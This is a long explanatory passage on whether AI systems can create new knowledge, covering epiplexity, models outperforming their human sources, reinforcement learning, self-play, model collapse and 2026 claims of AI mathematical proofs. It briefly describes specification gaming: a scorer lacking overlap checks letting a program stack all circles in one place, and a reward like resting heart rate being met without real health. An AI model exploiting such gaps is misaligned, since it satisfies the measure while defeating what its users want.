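Finzi and colleagues begin with randomness. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret starting value, the seed, into a long string of bits. If the seed has 256 bits, the string can have no more than 256 bits of Shannon entropy, even if it is a billion bits long. But an observer who lacks the seed, and has only a feasible amount of time, can't distinguish the string from a billion coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the output of any generator that meets cryptographers' standard is almost maximally random. Nobody has proved that these generators exist, but cryptographers widely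 assume it. So, relative to this observer, a deterministic program has created a great deal of random information.

But random information is of little use to a learner. A file of passwords is hard to predict, yet studying it teaches you nothing you could use elsewhere. The code of an algorithm is also hard to predict at first, but someone who studies it learns patterns that can help with other code. We therefore need to separate what the observer can learn from what will keep looking random.

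To do this, imagine that you must send someone a set of data, X, using as few bits as possible. You may first send a program, P, that assigns a probability to every possible version of the data. You then send whatever is needed to pick out the actual version, which takes about log₂ 1/P(X) bits. A better program makes this second part shorter, but the program itself takes up space, so it pays to include a pattern only if it saves more bits than it costs. Finally, the program must run within a time limit, T. The best program under these conditions, P*, is the one that minimises

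|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E means the average over the data sets that might have come up. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program, S_T(X) = |P*|. The rest of the message, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is what still looks random.

No program predicts a million coin flips better than one that treats heads and tails as equally likely. That program is very short, so epiplexity is close to zero, and H_T is a million bits. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both are tiny. Data with high epiplexity need a long program because they contain many patterns worth describing.

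### How to estimate it

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and use them as the programs. A network's weights take up a lot of space, most of which may be wasted, so simply counting them would greatly overstate what the network has learned. The researchers' simpler method uses the training curve instead. Before the network trains on each new piece of data, they record its penalty for predicting that piece, in bits. They subtract the penalty that the finished network would incur on the same piece, and add up the differences:

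|P*| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

Here Zᵢ is the i-th piece of data, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the network at the end. On a graph, the sum is the area between the falling curve and its final level. If the excess penalty averages a tenth of a bit over ten million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. The area is large when the network keeps improving for a long time. It is small for pure noise, because the curve never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the curve drops at once and stays flat.

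The researchers admit that this method is not rigorous. They also use a stricter one, in which they train a second network on the output of the first and add up the differences between the two networks' predictions. The simple method typically gives figures several times larger, but the two methods generally rank data sets similarly. The estimates are therefore better for comparing data sets than for measuring absolute amounts.

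### Simple rules that produce a lot to learn

The clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Only 256 such rules exist, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues applied a rule 48 times to rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the final row from the starting row.

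| Rule | What happened in training | Left over as random | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The network quickly learned to predict perfectly | Little | Little |
| 30 | The network made no progress | The maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | The network kept improving slowly | A moderate amount | High |

All three cases are alike by the classical measures, because the starting row and the rule completely determine the final row. Yet rule 54 gave the networks a lot to learn, while rule 30, with almost the same amount of calculation, gave them only apparent noise. Computation can increase what there is to learn, but it doesn't always.

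A second experiment required a network to infer missing information, as a detective does. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on predicting the criminal's name at the end of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a reader has to reason from the clues to predict the name. In the experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The researchers showed a network the sequence and only part of the table. The network learned to use the part it could see and to infer the rest from the sequence so far. The program that made the data had the whole table, so it never inferred anything. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the network saw all of it or none of it.

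Even the order of the data matters. The researchers trained networks on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final board first. Working out the moves from the board is harder than working out the board from the moves, and the board-first order produced higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks that had learned from that order were as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

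These results come from small networks and mostly artificial data, and the theory behind them is less developed than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Logarithmic growth is very slow; the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40. They think a short program can probably produce data with far more epiplexity than the program's length, but they have not proved it.

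### Where AlphaZero's information came from

Finzi and colleagues give the same answer to the puzzle about AlphaZero, that the information in its weights came from the computation. With unlimited time, a player could trace every line of play to the end of the game and always choose the best move. The program for this is short, so for that player perfect chess contains little information. But nobody has the time to run it. A player with limited time instead needs many partial patterns about openings, tactics and what a piece is worth in a given position, which take up a lot of space.

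The paper does not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero, so this is an interpretation, but one of its experiments shows the same effect on a small scale. Networks that had to predict 64 steps of rule 54 in one go learned more structure as their computing budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, a network that worked through intermediate steps did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. That network had probably learned the simple rule and had enough time to apply it repeatedly, so it did not need the more intricate knowledge.

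The objection that AlphaZero only unpacked information already in the rules is partly right, because epiplexity depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that a learner who sees only the prices from a program that simulates financial crises has much to discover, but that the epiplexity can collapse if the learner also gets the program's code. However, code helps an observer only if the observer has the computing power to run it. Someone with the rules of chess and the AlphaZero program, but without thousands of hours on specialised processors, still can't play like AlphaZero. If "unpacking" takes that much work and yields strategies that no person knew, then it is a form of discovery, just as factoring a large number would be.

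People chose AlphaZero's game, training procedure and scoring, as they did for Samuel's program. Dembski is right that a program with no information about its problem would have failed. But people did not supply the facts about good chess that AlphaZero found.

High epiplexity also doesn't mean that what a system has learned is useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that their measure counts structure whatever its content, so a network could learn a great deal about rule 54 and be useless for everything else. Developers can't simply train a network to maximise epiplexity either, because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out, existing estimates don't provide a direct training signal that takes little compute. And a model that trains repeatedly on its own output may get worse, which researchers call model collapse.

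### Facts from outside

Everything so far concerns a closed system, which calculates from what it already has. The data processing inequality limits what such a system can know about the world. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still be unable to work out a card's rank from its suit or tell whether it is raining. With enough time, it could factor a number or find a better chess opening, because those answers follow from information it already has.

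But the inequality applies only when Z is computed from Y alone. Suppose that the system also has a thermometer, a telescope or a robot that carries out chemical experiments, and let R be a new reading. What the system then has to go on is

I(X;Y,R) = I(X;Y) + I(X;R|Y)

The last term is how much information the reading adds about X if you already have Y. It is greater than zero whenever the reading depends on something about X that the earlier data left uncertain. Medawar's law allows this too, since it limits what anyone can deduce from a given set of observations but does not prevent them from making new ones.

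*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives epiplexity a second meaning that fits this case, the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. An agent can't increase this quantity by thinking alone, but it can by observing.

Suppose a robot makes a compound nobody has made before and measures its melting point. People may have built the robot, written its software and chosen the compound, but none of them supplied the melting point, because none of them knew it. The same would be true if a human chemist had taken the reading from an instrument somebody else had built. But if the thermometer is faulty, or the sample is impure in a way the system cannot detect, later calculation cannot recover the true value from that reading.

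## Can a system trained on human work outperform the people it learned from?

During pretraining, a language model learns almost entirely from what people have written, and its penalty is lowest when it predicts exactly what they would write, including their mistakes. One might therefore expect it to equal its most capable source at best. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to formally examine whether a model can do better. The title refers to a model outperforming every expert who produced its training data.

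### Imitation and voting

They begin by proving that perfect imitation cannot achieve this. Suppose that k experts produced the data, that each was equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model reproduces the overall pattern of answers exactly. The model then gives each answer as often as the experts do on average, so its expected score, R, is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

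A system that perfectly imitates a group of people performs at the group's average, so it can't outperform the best of them. If three chess players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a system that imitates all three equally finds it 60% of the time.

But the software that runs a model can adjust the model's probabilities before drawing an answer, using a setting called temperature, τ. It usually does this by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, nothing changes. If the model gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, they become about 69% and 31% at τ = 0.5, and about 98% and 2% at τ = 0.1. When τ is close to zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely move. That is the move the experts as a group would have chosen most often, so a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among them.

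Voting helps if people make different mistakes. Suppose three independent judges are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If the judges always err on the same cases, the majority is right only 60% of the time. And if a misconception is so common that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three independent judges is right only 35.2% of the time.

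Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained three models, each with 50 million weights, on games from Lichess, an online chess site. The models' training games were limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each game was a string of characters, and the models learned to predict the next character. The researchers did not give them a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model that could not produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

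At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, clearly above any player they had learned from. The 1500 model did not outperform the players it had learned from. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, because weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

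The researchers think the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In common positions, they found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that random slips don't explain the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Three models are a small sample, but the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic of voting. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

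### Specialists who know different things

The proof about perfect imitation assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered every question. In practice, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds two routes, skill selection and skill generalisation, to the voting route, which it calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model learns to answer each kind of question the way people who know the subject would. This works if experts write more often about what they know than about what they get wrong. In skill generalisation, the model combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

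They tested all three routes by generating text from simulated experts about a fictional world, so the models could not already know the answers. In the voting test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, yet the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is possible because about 20 experts agree on the right answer to each question, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. In the selection test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mainly about those, and with enough experts the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

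Generalising by combining facts from different experts was harder. For example, one expert might know which company Ann works for and another might know which city the company is in, but neither knows the city where Ann's employer is. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a crude guessing strategy. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step (here, the company) before answering.

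So a model can outperform every contributor to its training data just by voting, selecting and combining. It can do this without going beyond what the contributors know collectively. Apart from conclusions like the one about Ann, everything these models got right was already known to at least one expert. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

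### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task rather than for imitating people. If the model happens to find a better method than any in its data, training can make it use that method more often. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in language models.

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the proportion of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

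pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model is right one time in a hundred, its chance of getting at least one correct answer is 1% in one attempt (pass@1), about 72% in 128 attempts (pass@128) and almost 100% in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). A large k is meant to show what a model is able to do, since k = 1 shows only what it usually does.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematical benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1%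 to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 100% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5% to 50%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only one.

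Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not give them new ways of reasoning. To check that the base models were not just reaching correct answers by luck, they examined 25 hard arithmetic problems that a base model had solved, and found that it had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions could solve problems that its base model could not.

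Later work supports this for some kinds of training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a model to solve unfamiliar arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the end, or both. Reinforcement learning taught the models that knew both methods when to use each, and their accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and none of the models invented another. (For the models that knew both methods, there was little to gain from inventing a third.)

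Yet "could already produce" is a matter of degree. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to practically every string of tokens, so with enough attempts it would produce any proof that fits within its length limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even randomly chosen tokens would eventually form a correct solution, but reply that their base models needed only a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. That is a fair reply for the problems they tested, but it leaves open what happens when a base model fails a thousand times in a row.

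### Building new skills from old ones

*ProRL* (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longer training extended what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions.

Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test using Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for it and new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, the base model failed every problem in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because when every attempt scores zero, there are no successes to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later went back to rewarding only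 programs that passed every test. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 training steps, but then performance rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole family.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen skills a model already has. But people designed the partial credit that got the model started, and the models in the same study still did badly on problems that required a different kind of solution from those in training.

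Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked what the new skills consist of. They first taught a model what individual functions do to a string of letters, such as reversing it. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then taught it to handle combinations it had not seen, including some of more than two functions. Training the model to predict the next token in the same data did not have this effect. In their post about the work, they argue that the sceptical results hold only on tasks where the base model already does well. According to a blog post with the same title as the paper, the base model nearly caught up on single functions when given many attempts, but not on combinations of three or more.

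In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed a model developing new procedures. The model had learned to rewrite strings one step at a time, using rules such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". The researchers then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final symbol within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. It had begun to combine steps, turning "bae" straight into "a", although nobody had shown it a combined step.

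The length limit slightly exaggerates this result, since the base model might have solved some of these problems under a higher limit. Training added a set of shortcuts. But shortcuts are a large part of expertise, and mathematicians also turn long arguments into lemmas to avoid repeating them. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in a pretrained language model with four billion weights, which learned to simplify logical circuits. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied one kind of shortcut that training had never required.

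In the rewriting experiment, however, models whose pretraining contained few chains of consecutive reductions never reliably developed shortcuts. What training rewards also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had practised two mathematical skills separately, often scoring more than 69% on each, nearly always failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that practice on single functions did not teach a model to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a four-billion-weight model trained on problems chained in pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

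The two sides therefore disagree less about the evidence than about what counts as new. If a base model already succeeds occasionally, reinforcement learning mostly makes it succeed more often. If it almost never succeeds but has the component skills, training can combine them into procedures that it almost never used before. The parity reply applies to the objection that the components came from people. The experiments are evidence that reinforcement learning can create new procedures, but their models are small by current standards, so the results are weaker evidence of how often this happens in the largest systems.

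### Learning without human examples

In the game of Go, DeepMind removed the human examples altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It started with random weights and learned by self-play, in a repeating cycle:

- For any position, a neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
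- A search program uses these outputs to explore promising lines of play. After 1,600 such explorations, it has a better set of move probabilities than the network's own.
- The program plays both sides of a game by following the search, and the rules determine the winner.
- The training program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's and its estimates come closer to the actual result.

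AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way to Samuel's draughts program, but Samuel had to supply the measures for judging a position, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network learned which features of the board mattered.

After playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

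AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, shogi and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with thousands of specialised processors generating games in parallel. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

As with Samuel's program, people still supplied the rules, the search method, the learning procedure and the aim of winning. But they supplied no examples of good play, so human skill did not limit the program's.

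### Why games are easy, and what might replace them

Games suit this method unusually well. A computer can play one in seconds at almost no cost, the simulation is perfect because the rules define everything that can happen, and the result is beyond dispute. By contrast, a medical researcher testing whether a drug prevents dementia may wait ten years for one answer, and people may still argue about what it means.

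Self-play also has the less obvious advantage of automatically supplying problems at the right level. When a program plays an equally strong opponent, one side usually wins, so there is always something to learn from, and the opponent improves as the program does. Mathematics and programming have verifiers but lack this automatic supply of suitable problems. That is why Sun and colleagues' model learned nothing from all-or-nothing scoring until partial credit had given it a start.

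David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should learn from their own experience. In their view, developers are running out of high-quality human data, and imitation cannot produce insights that people don't yet have. They suggest that a model trained to copy human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events in terms of spirits. To surpass the people it learned from, it would have to make predictions, act on them and observe what happened. They want future systems to learn continuously over months or years from the effects of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable results such as exam scores or a person's resting heart rate.

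Silver and Sutton's point about ancient physics is good and agrees with the data processing inequality. Their case for expecting rapid progress is weaker. Both have spent their careers on reinforcement learning, and their best examples come from games and formal mathematics, where systems can gain experience easily and a computer can check the result. A measurable reward may also be a poor stand-in for what people want, since a person can lower their resting heart rate without becoming healthier overall. Yue and colleagues doubt present methods, but they also suggest that longer interaction with an environment might produce the new reasoning they failed to find.

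### When a model trains on its own output

If systems generate their own training data, their errors may build up and lead to model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a language model on text from Wikipedia, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the output has little variety and little connection to the original data.

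Even a model as simple as a bell curve can collapse when it is repeatedly refitted to its own output. Suppose you fit a bell curve to the heights of 100 people, draw 100 imaginary heights from it, fit a new curve to those, and keep repeating the process. If you calculate variance by dividing by the sample size, a sample of 100 has on average 1% less variance than the curve it came from. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value, and after 500 rounds it is less than 1%. Very tall and very short people disappear because a small sample often contains none, and nothing in later rounds restores them.

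The result depends on discarding the original data. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept 10% of the real text in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing it. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error then does not exceed about 1.64 times that of the first generation, however many generations follow. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error keeps growing.

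To improve, and not just avoid collapse, a system trained on its own output needs a way to distinguish good output from bad. AlphaZero trained entirely on its own games without collapsing, because the rules determined who had won each one. A verifier can similarly check proofs and programs, though imperfectly. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains a model to copy its own successful attempts. The simpler method improved the model quickly and then stalled. It judged attempts only by their final answers, so it also taught the model to copy any invalid steps in the successful ones. Reinforcement learning did better because it also used the failed attempts, making a step less likely if it appeared more often in failures than in successes.

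## Have machines found out things that nobody knew?

Experiments with small models can show that training produces new procedures, but nobody was looking for those procedures. A stronger test is whether AI systems have answered questions that people wanted to answer and couldn't. By late 2026 there were several well-documented claims that they had, and a sceptic can raise similar doubts about all of them. The system may only have recombined what people had already written. People may have steered it toward the answer, or picked one good result out of many bad ones. Its developers may not have reported their failures.

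The table shows who did what in six cases. Lean, which appears in three of them, is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

| Case | Who chose the problem | What checked the answers | What the machine found | Who confirmed it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Researchers | The rules of chess, in self-play | Ideas that seem to go beyond human chess knowledge | Four grandmasters, who learned to use them | Whether they help in ordinary games |
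| AlphaEvolve | Its users | A scoring program, usually the user's | Better algorithms and mathematical constructions | Anyone who runs the programs | How much the users' tuning contributed |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Thomas Bloom, a mathematician | Lean | Proofs about open conjectures | An automatic proof checker | How success depends on budget |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | Lean | A proof that a smooth flow can break down | OpenAI's Lean check; outside mathematicians believe the proof | Credit, and what people can learn from it |
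| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic | Lean | Crucial steps of a proof | The organisations behind Lean and its library | Who contributed what, and why the proof works |
| ART enzymes | Anthropic | Laboratory experiments by people | A repeating DNA pattern beside an unusual enzyme gene | No peer reviewers yet | What it does, and who found it first |

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

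AlphaZero is the system least likely to have recombined human knowledge, because it had no human games to learn from. But its knowledge is hard to extract from the network's weights. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network's internal activity for patterns corresponding to chess concepts. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that did not seem to appear in human games.

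They then tried to teach these concepts to four top grandmasters. Each player attempted positions that illustrated a concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new positions of the same kind. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge about chess that people did not have but can learn.

Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Using a concept in a position chosen to illustrate it is also easier than noticing during a game that it applies. The researchers selected which concepts to teach, so we can't tell how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But the concepts they selected were already in the network.

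### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, does draw on human knowledge, because it relies on language models. It also tests their suggestions automatically. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the system maintains a population of computer programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. It then repeats a cycle:

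- It selects some of the better programs found so far.
- A language model alters them to make new candidates.
- A scoring program, usually written by the user, evaluates each candidate.
- The candidates with the best scores become starting points for further changes.

Suppose you want to pack circles into a square as tightly as possible. You might start with a program that places them in straight rows. The language model might suggest shifting every second row, and the scorer would then measure how much of the square the circles fill. Most suggestions will probably make the packing worse, but a bad suggestion wastes only a little computing time.

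AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Methods with fewer than 48 exist, but they can't be reused on larger grids in the same way. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method without trusting a language model, by writing out the formulas and seeing that they give the right product.

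Nobody had written the final program before, although the language model's suggestions owe a great deal to code that people wrote. The scores depended on how the candidates performed, which the user did not know in advance. Unreported failures are not much of a problem here either, since *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* covers 67 problems and reports that the system only matched the best known solution on most of them, while improving on it in several. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an independent, open-source program of the same type matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

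The doubt about steering is stronger. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. If a scorer for the circle problem did not check for overlaps, the best-scoring program might put all the circles in the same place. Finding such gaps takes expertise and is a substantial part of the work, but it is different from knowing the solution.

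### Erdős problems with a fixed budget

AI developers have often announced solutions to problems posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, hundreds of which remain open. Ability is hard to judge from such announcements, because a company that solved five problems out of 500 can make the same announcement as one that tried only five. OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called one result fantastic for $2,000 but added that the true price should include any failed attempts.

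Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore gave every system the same problems and budget in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who maintains a website that lists Erdős problems, selected those that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 open in August 2026. These became 68 conjectures in Lean. He required that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

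According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each system gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can run code and consult a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access. It must submit a Lean proof that the conjecture is true or that it is false. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement and adds no assumptions.

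GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems the researchers evaluated, solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). Epoch AI also keeps a list of solutions from any source, which had reached 17 by 29 October. It includes solutions from Epoch's own less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets, and from outsiders, whether or not they used AI. Many of the 17 came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI in October. Comparing the 17 with Astra's two would be misleading, because 17 is not the score of any one system.

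A low success rate suggests that a system is unreliable, but its successes are still new. Nobody knew a proof of any of these conjectures in August 2026, and the training data for all the models Epoch has tested was collected by June, so the models cannot have memorised the answers. They may have combined known techniques, but the parity reply applies, since mathematicians usually do the same.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

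The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without bound in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

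In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, shrinking as it speeds up. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid throughout, and the fluid's energy stays finite.

About 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt at the same time. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. But OpenAI's staff made several important decisions:

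- They started the project after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems.
- They told separate groups of agents to try to prove or disprove that flows always stay smooth.
- When some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it and gave them the Euler solution.
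- They used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on to the others.

Assigning credit is difficult. For example, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline but "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary.

This is substantial steering, but most of what the staff passed on came from the agents. People also could not have supplied the proof just by choosing the right answer. If 10,000 agents had each written a different proof and somebody had picked the correct one, the choice would have contributed at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13 bits of information. That is too little to specify three random letters, and the manuscript is 166 pages long.

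The possibility that the system borrowed unpublished human work is harder to dismiss. The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, they had shown that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force pushes on the fluid. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but admits it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies'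 tools for unpublished work.

OpenAI's Euler result is also different because it involves no outside force, and the company says the proofs differ significantly. Even if information did leak, the pair had solved an Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes, so the agents still had to find the rest.

OpenAI was fairly open about its other attempts. It tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and reported no solution to the five Millennium problems besides Navier–Stokes. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens in total, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. These figures don't give a fair success rate, because OpenAI moved agents off the other problems before they had finished.

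NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have found it very hard to read. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract "any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. The headline exaggerates, because people did learn that a smooth flow can break down. But mathematicians wanted the answer partly for the methods and insights they expected to gain from finding it, and so far they have gained few.

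In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. It is therefore safest to count each result only after checkers confirm it. Even then, we could not tell from the number of confirmed results how often the model fails.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was a Lean library of about 17 million lines, and he published no human-readable version. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of a file, but not that the statement is the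 Riemann hypothesis.

People therefore had to check the statement as well. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library) certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They used several proof-checking programs written in different languages, so that the same fault was unlikely to occur in all of them. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Institute will not consider awarding its prize until at least two years after publication.

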